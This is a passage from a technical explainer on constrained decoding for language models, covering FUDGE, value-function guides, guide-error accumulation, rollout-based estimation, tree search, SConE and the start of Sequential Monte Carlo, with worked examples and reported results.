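For topic control, the model continued 20 neutral openings on seven topics, each defined by a list of words. The guide predicted whether a given word would appear later in the text. Adding the log-probabilities for the entire list would have pushed the model to use every word on it, so Yang and Klein scaled the sum down to the equivalent of four words. They scored methods by the average number of different words per output from a held-out list of related words, so a method could not score well by repeating the original list.

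FUDGE scored 0.59 on success, compared with 0.48 for PPLM, 0.28 for fine-tuning and 0.22 without steering. Its perplexity was 40.7, close to the unsteered 37.1. In a direct comparison, human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and 45% of PPLM's, with similar fluency. FUDGE generated all 420 samples in about 15 minutes, while PPLM needed a few hours. Steering more strongly, by scaling the sum to eight words instead of four, raised success to 0.76 but, as expected, also raised perplexity, to 56.5.

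A simpler baseline added a fixed bonus to every listed word without predicting the outcome. It scored 0.14, worse than no steering, because it tended to repeat the listed words. Its perplexity under GPT was 33.8, which looked better than the unsteered model's. Under Transformer-XL, another language model, its perplexity was 7,802, compared with 34 for the unsteered text. This discrepancy is reason enough to measure perplexity under two models.

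In the third experiment, FUDGE made translations of informal Spanish speech more formal. A formality classifier's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, hardly changed (22.03 before, 22.18 after). A pipeline that translated first and then rewrote the result with a style-transfer model scored 0.97 for formality, but BLEU fell to 9.63 because the rewriting lost much of the original meaning. FUDGE's gain in formality was much smaller, and many of its edits only corrected punctuation or capital letters.

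### Value functions

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward, the value of a situation is the average reward that follows from it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines the value V of a prefix as the expected reward of the finished text if the base model continues from there. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the probability of success.

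Their steering rule, however, is not the one that FUDGE uses:

steered probability ∝ base probability × exp(λ × V)

At each token, this rule gives the best trade-off between a higher expected reward and a smaller departure from the base model. The strength λ sets the relative weight of the two. In the two-token example, "a" gets a probability of 64% when λ is 1 and 7% when λ is 5. Conditioning on the constraint requires 31%, which the rule produces only if λ happens to be about 2.75.

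For helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues use the logarithm of a classifier's score as the reward. The guide then predicts an average of logarithms, which penalizes risky tokens more heavily. If half the continuations of a prefix score 1 and half score 0.01, the average score is about 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1.

There are two main ways to train the value function. One is regression, which follows the FUDGE recipe with a numerical reward. This means sampling a text from the base model, scoring it, and training the guide to predict that score from every prefix. Each target is noisy because it reflects only one of the many ways the prefix could have continued.

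The other method uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the example, the value of the empty prefix is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Training computes the target for each prefix from the guide's current predictions for its extensions, and uses the real reward only for complete texts. Mudgal and colleagues call this CD-Q. Averaging over every possible next token reduces noise in the targets, but they are only as good as the guide's predictions. Training also requires the base model's probabilities at each prefix.

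When both kinds of guide predicted the length of finished responses, the regression guide's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's. But the two were about equally accurate at predicting which of two responses people had preferred. On test data, the regression guide was right 62.9% of the time and CD-Q 63.1%, while a reward model trained directly on complete responses was right 70.9% of the time.

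Later papers try to improve the training signal. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticizes regression for pushing every prefix toward the same final reward, although some tokens matter much more than others. Its alternative loss requires only that the predictions for a text match the reward in aggregate, so they can vary from prefix to prefix. However, a correct aggregate doesn't ensure that any single prediction is correct. With enough samples, ordinary regression would average out to the right values, so its weakness is noise rather than a wrong target.

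### Steering by token or by block

A value function can also choose between longer pieces of text. In blockwise decoding, the base model generates K alternative continuations of M tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest predicted value and repeats the process from there. This is best-of-n applied to short stretches of text, using the predicted value in place of the final score.

On the task of making responses longer, Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 matched ordinary best-of-n with 50 complete drafts, and the user waits for only one block before text appears. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise steering improved responses substantially and token-by-token steering improved them little, but neither matched best-of-n. Larger blocks generally worked better, up to 32 tokens, the longest they tried. One likely reason is that the value of a whole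 phrase is easier to predict than that of a single token.

Like best-of-n, blockwise selection does not sample from the target distribution. In the two-token example, with one-token blocks and an exact guide, "a" is selected only if all K candidates are "a". This happens 41% of the time for K = 4 and 11% for K = 10, and no whole number K gives exactly the target of 31%.

*KARL* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for information, uses even larger pieces. The agent drafts several candidates for each step, such as a search query, a summary or a final answer, and a value model picks the most promising. KARL runs several of these guided searches in parallel, then uses the value model's scores to choose one answer or to weight a vote among the answers. A value model with four billion parameters was enough to improve the results.

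### Choosing the training texts

Samples from the base model are the natural training data, because the success probability depends on how the base model would continue the prefix. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, regression on these samples leads to the same kind of solution as training on the true values. Labelling the samples requires a checker or classifier for complete texts, which may have to be obtained separately.

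The formality guide in FUDGE learned from an outside corpus of labelled English sentences. Like a GeDi guide trained on film reviews, it predicts from how texts in its training corpus continue, not from how the base model would continue. When this mismatch causes problems, the guide does well on held-out sentences from its corpus but has little effect on whether the output meets the constraint, or changes unrelated wording. One remedy is to train a classifier on the complete sentences in the corpus, use it to label samples from the base model, and train the guide on prefixes of those samples.

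Changing the base model creates a similar mismatch, though it is sometimes harmless. Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-Q for the smallest PaLM 2 model and applied it without retraining to two larger ones, where it still performed about as well as best-of-n. All three models belong to one family, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between models from different developers.

Steering also changes which prefixes the guide has to judge. A successful guide leads the sampler to texts that the base model rarely writes, where the guide has seen few examples. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) addresses this by alternating between exploration and training, so that later rounds include more high-reward texts. But if the steered model finishes the training texts, the guide learns the success rate of steered continuations, which is usually higher than the base model's. This is a problem for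 anyone who wants to sample from the target distribution. To keep the guide estimating the base model's success rate, one can collect prefixes from the steered model but let the unsteered base model finish them.

### Rare successes

If only one base-model sample in 1,000 satisfies the constraint, a million samples contain about 1,000 successes, spread over very different texts. A classifier that always predicts failure is right 99.9% of the time but gives no guidance.

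Yang and Klein did not balance successes and failures when training their couplet guides, and they expect that balancing would have helped. But balancing distorts the predictions, just as GeDi's assumption that labels are equally common does. In the two-token example, "a" and "b" get 0.24 and 0.96 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. The correction is to convert each prediction to odds, multiply by the true odds of success (0.26/0.74) and convert back to a probability.

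Ordinary squared error also penalizes errors in small probabilities too little. Predicting 0.05 instead of 0.01 gets the same penalty as predicting 0.55 instead of 0.51, but the first error multiplies a token's steered weight by five and the second barely changes it. Weng and colleagues therefore train the full-text classifier in their method with squared error between logarithms, which makes the penalty for the first error about 450 times that for the second. They define the attribute as the absence of something rare, such as toxicity, so that the rare texts have scores near zero. The logarithmic loss needs graded scores because the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

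### How errors accumulate

An exact guide makes token-by-token sampling exact, but an inexact one loses this guarantee. Suppose the guide scores "a" at 0.2 and "b" at 0.8, instead of 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by the model's probability then gives 0.16 for both tokens, so "a" is sampled 50% of the time instead of 31%. If the guide is exact at the second token, every output ends in "!" and passes the check, so no later step corrects how often "a" is chosen.

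Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study how such errors grow with length. In one example, the base model chooses uniformly among the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the constraint forbids *c*, so the target contains *a* and *b* in equal proportions. The guide is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a small percentage.

With an error of 2%, each step favours a over b by a factor of 1.02. After 100 letters, a string of only a's is 1.02^100, or about 7.2, times as likely as a string of only b's, although the two should be equally likely. The errors compound because each step uses its own set of scores and never divides out the previous overestimate.

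This factor of seven applies to the two most extreme strings. Most strings mix the letters, so their errors largely cancel, and the total variation distance from the target is about 0.04. This distance grows roughly with the error times the square root of the length, so a 20% error over the same 100 letters gives about 0.35. Rohatgi and colleagues' general guarantee is much looser because it covers the worst possible combination of errors. For a 2% error over 100 tokens, its bound is about 20, which is uninformative because total variation distance can't exceed 1.

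The error doesn't accumulate if the guide satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, even if its values are wrong. Such a guide is the exact value function for a slightly different constraint, so the sampler produces exact samples from a slightly wrong target. The bound for a 2% error is then about 0.2 at any length. A guide defined by the ratio between a second language model's probabilities and the base model's always satisfies the equation, but a separately trained classifier usually doesn't.

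A delay in the guide's scores can be worse than small random errors. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the guide's score reflects whether a token is good or bad only after the next token has appeared. The guide therefore gives all candidates for the current token the same score and leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. Something similar can happen in real text when a complete clause is much easier to judge than half of one. A guide with this problem scores finished sentences accurately but has almost no effect on which words the sampler chooses.

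### Going back, or intervening less

A delayed or inaccurate guide may still give a low score later, after a mistake has been made, and a sampler that can delete tokens can then back up. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a random walk that either adds a token or removes the last one. It weights each possible addition by the token's base probability times the guide's score for the extended prefix, and it weights removal by the guide's score for the current prefix.

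In the two-token example with the wrong scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the first move reaches "a" or "b" equally often. From "a", the weight for going back is 0.2 and the weight for adding "!" is 0.1, so the walk finishes only a third of the time. From "b", the weights are 0.8 and 0.9, and it finishes 53% of the time. If the program stops at the first complete output, "a" has a share of 39%, already closer to 31% than the original 50%. If the walk runs for long enough, its complete outputs follow the target exactly, provided that the final check is exact. (In the formal version, the walk also stays in place half the time, a technical condition for convergence.)

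The experiments by Rohatgi and colleagues stopped at the first complete output to save time. In one, a small language model had to complete a string of round and square brackets so that all of them balanced, starting from an opening it handled badly. For each method, they drew 3,000 samples without checking the final output:

| Method | Average steps | Valid | Different valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
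| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Guide, token by token | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 at every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always picking the best candidate gave the highest validity but produced only 18 different answers. VGB kept the variety but took 23 times as many steps. The momentum variant, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, needed much less computation. In a further test, however, its distribution was no closer to the target than that of simple token-by-token guidance.

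That further test used 12 openings and an exact final check. VGB came closer to the target than token-by-token guidance on all 12, taking between 315 and 508 steps on average. Plain rejection sampling took between 276 and 981, and it needed fewer steps than VGB on two of the openings. At success rates of a few percent, VGB saves fewer steps over rejection sampling than one might expect.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of guide errors by forbidding tokens whose predicted value falls below a threshold c and leaving the relative probabilities of all others unchanged. An error then matters only if it moves a token's predicted value across the threshold. In practice, the sampler draws a few candidates from the base model and accepts the first that passes, or the one with the highest predicted value if none does.

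This method aims to leave safe outputs unchanged rather than to sample from the target distribution. In the two-token example, a threshold of 0.5 removes "a", and a threshold of 0.05 leaves its probability at 80%. If the values are exact, the method limits how often the filter interferes with text that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt that the base model answers safely 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.3 would interfere with at most about 5% of the safe answers.

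To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the guide's predictions. The filter produced a higher share of harmless responses than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it was already ahead on all three datasets before they added noise. On one dataset, the heaviest noise lowered the filter's score from 93.5% to 87.5%, while Controlled Decoding stayed at 79.5%. The results are better evidence of the filter's overall performance than of its robustness to errors in the guide.

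### Checking a guide

Classification accuracy is the easiest thing to measure. A guide with low accuracy is unlikely to steer well, but high accuracy is only weak evidence of good steering. In the two-token example, the exact scores of 0.1 and 0.9 and the faulty scores of 0.2 and 0.8 both predict failure for "a" and success for "b". Both sets of predictions are right 90% of the time, but the exact scores give "a" a 31% share and the faulty scores give it 50%.

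A calibration check would expose the difference. The base model completes prefixes held out from the guide's training, and the success rate is computed for each group of prefixes with similar predicted scores. If only 10% of the prefixes with a score of 0.2 succeed, the guide overestimates their chance of success. For rare constraints, the groups near zero need the most samples because small absolute errors there change the ratios between scores most. Repeating the check on prefixes from steered generation also helps, since these may differ considerably from the base model's own.

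Good calibration is not enough either. In the example, a guide that returns 0.26 for every first token is perfectly calibrated but has no effect. One must therefore also compare its scores for different next tokens after the same prefix. The Bellman equation provides another test, which needs no labels. The score of a prefix should equal the average score of its extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Large gaps between the two suggest the kind of inconsistency that accumulates over long texts.

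A filter's threshold can be calibrated without correcting the scores. Einbinder and colleagues sample safe responses from the base model and choose the threshold so that the filter would have interfered with no more than a chosen share of them. In their experiments, the actual rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the chosen one. The guarantee holds even for a poor guide, but it covers only safe responses, so such a guide can still let many unsafe ones through.

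## Estimating the outcome by sampling continuations

A guide has to learn success probabilities before generation starts. A program can instead estimate them during generation by having the base model finish the text many times and counting how often the result satisfies the constraint. This requires no training or second model, only a checker or classifier for complete texts, so it works immediately for new constraints.

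### The direct estimator

One decoding step goes as follows.

1. The program takes a set of candidate tokens and attaches each one to the prefix.
2. From each extended prefix, the base model writes k continuations to the end. These are the rollouts.
3. The checker reads every finished text. The share that passes is the estimate of that candidate's success probability. With a classifier, the estimate is the average score.
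4. The program multiplies each candidate's base probability by its estimate, rescales the products to sum to 1 and draws a token.

The estimate is unbiased however small k is, because each rollout passes with exactly the success probability. In the five-digit example from Özgü and colleagues, only one valid string in 17 starts with 0, but masking produces a leading 0 in half of all outputs. With 100 rollouts per digit, that share would typically be between 4% and 8%, close to the correct 5.9%.

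The next-token probabilities computed from these estimates are still biased when k is small, because they are ratios. In the two-token example, a single rollout per candidate gives each token an estimate of either 0 or 1. If the program repeats the step whenever both estimates are 0, it chooses "a" 9% of the time instead of 31%. With ten rollouts per candidate it chooses "a" 25% of the time, and with fifty, 30%.

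### How many rollouts it takes

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, limits the error. With probability 1 − α, an estimate from k rollouts is off by at most

√( ln(2/α) / 2k )

For 100 rollouts and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), this is √(3.69/200), or about 0.14. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and an error of 0.01 takes about 18,000. The limit applies to one candidate at a time. To hold for 200 candidates at once, it has to rise to 0.21.

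Nie and colleagues insert this limit into their bound δ/(m − δ), which converts an error in the estimates into a distance between next-token distributions. In the two-token example, m is 0.26. With 100 rollouts per token, δ is 0.15 for the two tokens together, and the bound is 1.3, which guarantees nothing. With 1,000 rollouts, the bound is 0.22. The bound is pessimistic here, since with 100 rollouts the share of "a" is typically off by only about six percentage points.

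Rare successes are much harder. If the success probability is p, the typical error of the estimate (one standard deviation) is √(p(1 − p)/k). Steering depends on the ratios between candidates, so the error matters relative to p:

relative error = √( (1 − p) / pk )

At p = 0.5, 100 rollouts give a relative error of 10%. At p = 0.001, the same precision takes about 100,000.

With too few rollouts, usually none succeed. At p = 0.001, 100 rollouts all fail 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000. If exactly one of the 100 succeeds, the estimate is 0.01, ten times the true value. Suppose two candidates have success probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, so the second deserves twice the weight. With 100 rollouts from each, all 200 fail 74% of the time, and the program must draw more or fall back on the base model's probabilities. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction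 risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the same two problems for a different rare event, a model reproducing a memorized passage almost word for word. Sampling often misses the event, and the estimate can be unreliable even when it doesn't.

### The cost per generated token

If the program considers 200 candidates and runs 100 rollouts of 50 tokens from each, it needs a million token evaluations to choose one token.

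| Method | Extra evaluations per generated token | Model that performs them |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi, two labels | 2 | small language model |
| FUDGE | 200 | small classifier |
| Rollouts | 1,000,000 | base model |

The guides must also be trained, but only once. Rollouts are independent, so running many in parallel can shorten the wait, though the total computation stays the same.

Rejection sampling is often a better use of this computation. Rollouts get shorter as the text nears its end, so a complete 50-token output takes about 25 million evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, the base model could write 490,000 complete drafts. Even if only one draft in 100,000 satisfied the constraint, the batch would contain at least one success more than 99% of the time, and the accepted drafts would follow the target distribution exactly. Rollouts have an advantage when success depends on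 a token that the base model rarely chooses, because they give every candidate token the same number of trials, however unlikely it is.

### Fewer candidates, shorter look-ahead, a cheaper model

Cutting the list from 200 candidates to 10 reduces the number of evaluations from a million to 50,000, but the shorter list is more likely to omit a helpful token that the base model ranks low.

The program can also stop each rollout after a few tokens. This works if a classifier can judge unfinished text, or if violations show early enough for the program to count how many rollouts are still legal. But a short look-ahead tends to understate the differences between candidates. Suppose the text has a 2% risk of breaking the constraint at each later token if the program picks one candidate, and a 4% risk if it picks another. Over 50 tokens, the chances of success are 36% and 13%, a ratio of 2.8. After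 five tokens, 90% and 82% of the rollouts are still legal, a ratio of only 1.1.

A smaller model can generate the rollouts instead of the base model. With more rollouts, the estimate then approaches the smaller model's success probability, not the base model's. This does no harm if the smaller model's success rates are all off by the same factor, since only their ratios matter. But if its rates in the two-token example are 0.3 and 0.7, the share of "a" is 63% instead of 31%.

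### Tree search with a classifier

Giving every candidate the same number of rollouts wastes most of them on clearly unsuitable tokens. Monte Carlo tree search, known from chess programs, selects where to run the next rollout after each one finishes. *PPL-MCTS* (Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak, 2022) adapted it to constrained text. The prefix is the root of a tree, and each branch adds a token. Each iteration has four steps.

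1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest priority until it reaches a point that it has not explored.
2. **Expansion.** The base model supplies the possible next tokens there, with their probabilities.
3. **Simulation.** The program draws one of these tokens and lets the base model continue to the end. A classifier scores the finished text.
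4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds the score to the running average of every branch on the path back to the root.

The priority of a branch is

average score + c × base probability × √(visits to the parent) / (1 + visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours likely tokens with few visits. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and 3 worked best in the experiments. Suppose that after ten iterations in the two-token example, "a" has six visits and an average score of 0.1, and "b" has four visits and an average of 0.9. Their priorities are 1.18 and 1.28, so the next iteration explores "b", although the base model gives "a" four times the probability of "b".

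After 50 iterations, the program outputs the most visited token and starts on the next one. With rollouts of 50 tokens, that takes about 2,500 token evaluations, 400 times fewer than the million above. But the search aims to find the single text that best combines high likelihood with satisfying the constraint, so its outputs don't follow the target distribution. Its averages also don't estimate the base model's success probability, because it keeps returning to the continuations that scored well.

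Even 50 full rollouts per token took a lot of computation for long texts, so Chaffin and colleagues ran them only on tweets, which were about 23 tokens long. For reviews, the classifier scored the unfinished text directly, as in FUDGE. They then tested short rollouts on French product reviews. The task was to write a positive or negative review, and a separately trained classifier judged the result. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between outputs, so a lower value means more variety.

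| Method | Accuracy | Perplexity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 79% | 8.3 | 0.23 |
| GeDi | 94% | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| Best of 50 samples | 92% | 14.3 | 0.12 |
| Tree search, no rollouts | 89% | 5.0 | 0.54 |
| Tree search, 10-token rollouts | 95% | 5.1 | 0.57 |

With rollouts of only five tokens, the search matched GeDi, and accuracy soon stopped rising as rollouts got longer. The search produced less varied text than the other methods. The text also tended to be repetitive, so Chaffin and colleagues penalized tokens that had already appeared.

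Three French speakers rated 50 reviews per method from 1 to 5. Tree search and GeDi scored nearly the same, at 4.43 and 4.46 for matching the intended sentiment and 4.05 and 4.19 for readability. Best-of-50 scored 4.00 for sentiment and 2.83 for readability, so its high perplexity reflected a loss of quality and not just the greater variety of sampled text. The base models were small GPT-2 models trained on each type of text, so the margins may not hold for current models.

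Short rollouts probably help because classifiers are poor at judging very short texts. Chaffin, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Which Discriminator for Cooperative Text Generation?*, plotted accuracy against prefix length for three types of classifier. All three started at chance, improved quickly and then plateaued. Adding a few tokens before scoring should therefore make the classifier more accurate when the prefix is short.

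In the same experiments, GeDi's main advantage largely disappeared in tree search. GeDi scores the whole vocabulary with one pass per label, which saves computation when the program compares many tokens at the same position. But the search usually explored a few branches deeply, and with two labels GeDi needed on average 1,685 more passes than a classifier that scores one text at a time. A classifier that reads only from left to right was slightly less accurate than one that reads in both directions. Because it could reuse its earlier computation, doubling the number of search iterations made up for the difference and still required less computation in total.

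Models trained by reinforcement learning may already have a suitable scorer for partial texts. Proximal policy optimization, a common training method, trains a value network alongside the language model. Developers usually discard this network after training, but Liu, Cohen and Pasunuru (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide a tree search. Because the network had learned to score partial outputs during training, it suited the search better than a classifier built for complete texts. On four text generation tasks, the trained model performed better with the search than without it.

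For code, the checker can replace the classifier. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) is a framework in which a branch's score depends on how often it has led to a program that violates no constraint. It also implements ASAp, which likewise expands candidates to completion but aims to reproduce the model's distribution over valid programs instead of finding the most likely one.

### What better estimates achieve

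*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* measures how much of masking's error each kind of estimate removes. It starts from speculative decoding, a widely used way to speed up generation in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting tokens ensures that the output follows the large model's distribution exactly.

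Adding a grammar mask to a speculative decoder doesn't necessarily keep the output faithful to the model, although this guarantee has led people to believe it does. Nie and colleagues prove that such a decoder reproduces the masked distribution if its only information about the constraint is the mask. It generates output faster but with the same bias, so it can't sample from the target whenever the masked distribution is different. In 33 combinations of model and constraint, the samples were within 0.007 of the masked distribution in total variation distance.

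The remedy is to include success probabilities in the decoder's target. The paper compares several ways to obtain them, with masking as the baseline. A one-step look-ahead appends the candidate token, finds the tokens that would be legal next and adds up their probabilities. This is exact in the two-token example, because only one token remains. For longer texts it overestimates success, because it ignores failures after the next token.

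One version of the look-ahead saves compute by not running the model again. It uses the probabilities from the current position in place of those after the candidate. In the two-token example, "!" is the only legal token after both "a" and "b", so this version gives both the same estimate and makes no correction.

Nie and colleagues tested all of these with a toy language model as the base model, on strings of up to 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep. There are 988 valid strings, few enough to compute the true distribution.

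| Estimate | Distance from target | Model runs per position |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.418 | 0 |
| One-step look-ahead, cheap | 0.359 | 0 |
| One-step look-ahead, full | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 1 rollout per candidate | 0.150 | 10.8 |
| 4 rollouts | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| 8 rollouts | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| 64 rollouts | 0.036 | 691.5 |
| Exact calculation | 0.014 | 0 (computed in advance) |

One rollout per candidate removed almost two thirds of the error, and eight removed nearly all of it. The exact calculation still has a measured distance of 0.014, which is noise from using 10,000 samples to measure it. Sixty-four rollouts did worse than eight, which Nie and colleagues attribute to this noise and to chance in a single set of estimates, so we can't rank the larger settings from these results.

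The theoretical bound was far too loose to predict these results. With eight rollouts, the largest error in any estimate was 0.565, which exceeds the average success probability of 0.467, so the bound doesn't apply. With 64 rollouts, the bound was still 1.06. The worst errors were probably on prefixes that the sampler rarely reached.

These conditions were easy for rollouts because the texts were short, there were few legal tokens, and nearly half of all continuations succeeded. Qwen3-8B produces a valid string from the same bracket grammar about once in ten million attempts, so estimating its success probability at the start to within 10% would take around a billion rollouts. Even on the toy model, Nie and colleagues consider rollouts too computationally demanding for live use and treat them as a reference for estimates that need less computation.

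The one-step look-ahead adds almost no computation, but it can make the result worse. On four small JSON languages, again with a toy model, it reduced the distance from 0.247 to 0.008 on one and increased it on the other three, for example from 0.843 to 0.880. In those three, a single token can change which continuations are legal so much that the probabilities from the previous position are misleading. Nie and colleagues suggest using the look-ahead to decide when to run rollouts, so that the program runs them only where the one-step values differ widely between candidates. They have not tested this as a complete method.

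The bias also affects choices that a user would notice. In a JSON language with three possible status messages, Qwen3-8B's target distribution gives "error" a probability of 8.8%. A speculative decoder with masking produced it 26.8% of the time, so a program acting on these messages would handle about three times as many errors as the target distribution implies. With exact success probabilities, the rate was 7.9%.

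### SConE: one draft and a gradient

Sampling-based methods normally use only the classifier's score for each sampled continuation. SConE (Semantic Control Estimator) also uses the classifier's gradient, which indicates how the score would change if the words were slightly different. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues designed it in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) for properties such as toxicity, where sampling finds too few continuations that satisfy the constraint.

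1. The program takes the base model's ten most likely next tokens and attaches each to the prefix.
2. It drafts a continuation of 25 tokens for each candidate. The base model supplies a rough version. ModernBERT, a model that fills in missing words from the context on both sides, then revises it by replacing blocks of tokens several times. The result needs only to be a plausible direction for the text, not polished prose.
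3. ModernBERT returns, for every position in the draft, the probability of each word that could stand there if the rest stayed the same. Multiplying these probabilities across positions defines a distribution over all texts of that length, with most of the weight on texts similar to the draft.
4. The classifier scores the draft and computes its gradient with respect to the draft's embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token or, when averaged, a text.
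5. The program computes the average embedding of all the nearby texts. Because the distribution treats positions as independent, this takes only a weighted sum of word embeddings at each position, with no need to list the texts.
6. It estimates the classifier's average score over the nearby texts with a linear approximation:

average score ≈ score of draft + gradient · (average embedding − draft embedding)

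7. It reweights the ten tokens with these estimates and draws one.

As an example of the sixth step, suppose the embedding is a single number that measures harshness. The draft has a harshness of 0.8, and the classifier gives it a 0.3 chance of being acceptable. The gradient is −1, so each reduction of 0.1 in harshness adds 0.1 to the score. If nearby texts have an average harshness of 0.5, which is 0.3 lower than the draft's, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The formula corrects for the draft being harsher than the average nearby text without scoring another text.

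The last step doesn't quite follow the next-token rule. In the published pseudocode, a softmax makes each token's weight proportional to the exponential of its estimate. With estimates of 0.1 and 0.9, "a" would get 64% instead of 31%, the same as under the Controlled Decoding rule with a strength of 1. The exponential keeps every weight positive, even when a linear approximation returns a negative estimate.

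Drafting 25 tokens once for each of ten candidates takes 250 tokens, plus the revisions and ten classifier runs with gradients. A graded score also distinguishes between two candidates when both would nearly always fail a yes-or-no check. But the method needs a classifier with a gradient, so it can't use a checker such as an SQL parser. In the developers' tests, the method satisfied constraints on toxicity, sentiment and topic more often than best-of-10.

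The linear approximation works only while the classifier's score changes roughly linearly between the draft and its neighbours. Classifier scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. Suppose the score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a position along the embedding. A draft at z = 5 scores 0.993, and the gradient there is almost zero. If half of the nearby texts are also at 5 and the other half are at −5, their true average score is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.96 because the slope at the draft doesn't reflect the drop further away. For a draft in the steep part, the formula can instead overestimate the change in score. At z = 0 the score is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, so if the nearby texts are all at 4, the formula gives 1.5, while their true score is 0.98.

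Treating the positions as independent causes errors too. If "very good" and "not bad" are both plausible at the end of a review, the distribution also includes "not good" and "very bad", which reverse the meaning. Because all the nearby texts resemble one draft, the estimate can also miss a very different continuation that is just as likely. More drafts would reduce this last error, but not the errors from the curve or from treating positions as independent. The estimate also depends on the probabilities ModernBERT assigns to words, which may differ from the base model's.

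### Rollouts as training labels

Rollouts that are too slow to run during generation can still provide the labels for training a guide. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) does this for a system that must judge whether it has enough evidence to answer a question. For each set of evidence, a fixed model writes K answers, a grader compares them with the correct answer, and the share of correct ones becomes the training target. The correct answer is known only during training, so the system could not compute this estimate after training even if rollouts were fast enough.

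Labeling 100,000 prefixes with ten 50-token rollouts each takes 50 million token evaluations, about as many as direct estimation needs for two 50-token outputs in the earlier calculation. A guide trained on these labels can then serve any number of requests for the same constraint.

FUDGE in effect uses one rollout per prefix, since each prefix inherits the label of the text it came from. At a success probability of 0.3, a label from one rollout has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the average of ten rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.14. With a fixed budget, however, using ten rollouts per prefix means training the guide on a tenth as many prefixes. Single labels on more varied prefixes may work just as well, because training averages out the noise across similar texts.

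A guide trained on perfect labels may still fail on a new constraint. Nie and colleagues trained small predictors on exact success probabilities from some JSON languages and tested them on others. With a toy base model and four languages, the average distance from the target was 0.565 with the low-compute look-ahead and 0.326 with the predictors. With Qwen3-8B and eight new languages, it fell only from 0.547 under masking to 0.525 with the predictors.

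## Sequential Monte Carlo step by step

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. It keeps these texts, whereas rollouts keep only the scores of the texts they generate. SMC gives each particle a weight that reflects how well it has fitted the constraint so far, and from time to time it replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. The particles that reach the end are the outputs.

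### Importance sampling

SMC builds on importance sampling, which draws from one distribution and corrects the draws so that they represent another. The distribution that supplies the draws is the proposal. Each complete text x gets an importance weight:

weight of x = P(x) × c(x) / q(x)

As before, P(x) is the base model's probability of x and c(x) is the constraint check; q(x) is the probability that the proposal produces x. The weights are low for texts that the proposal produces too often and high for texts that it produces too rarely. To return a single output, the program samples one of the texts with probability proportional to its weight.

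If the base model is the proposal, P(x) and q(x) cancel and every weight is 1 or 0. This amounts to rejection sampling with a fixed number of draws. Token masking is usually a better proposal because it never draws a token that immediately breaks the rule. At each position, masking divides the probability of every permitted token by their total, which we can call the allowed mass A. The ratio of P(x) to q(x) is therefore the product of the allowed masses along the text:

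weight of x = A₁ × A₂ × … × A_T

The program already computes these totals when it rescales the probabilities, so the correction adds almost no work.

In the two-token example, 80% of texts start with "a" under masking and 20% with "b". Suppose eight of ten particles start with "a" and two with "b". At the first position, the mask permits both tokens and A₁ is 1. At the second, it permits only "!", and A₂ is 0.1 after "a" and 0.9 after "b".

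| Particles | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with "a!" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 31% |
| 2 with "b!" | 0.9 | 1.8 | 69% |
| All 10 | | 2.6 | 100% |

The weights restore the correct shares. Their mean, 0.26, is also an estimate of Z, the probability that the base model satisfies the constraint.

Only about three runs in ten split exactly eight to two, and one in nine contains no "b". The estimate of Z still averages exactly 0.26 over many runs. The estimated share of "a" is biased because it is a ratio. It averages 39% with ten particles and 31.4% with 100, compared with a true value of 30.8%. In general, according to the tutorial *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), the estimate of Z is unbiased for any number of particles, while the weighted sample approaches the target distribution only as the number of particles grows.

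### The algorithm

Importance sampling compares weights only when all the texts are complete, so, like rejection sampling, it wastes computation on texts that went wrong early. SMC updates the weights after every token and moves the remaining computation to the texts with higher weights.

1. **Start.** The program makes N copies of the prompt, each with a weight of 1.
2. **Extend.** Each unfinished particle draws one token from the proposal.
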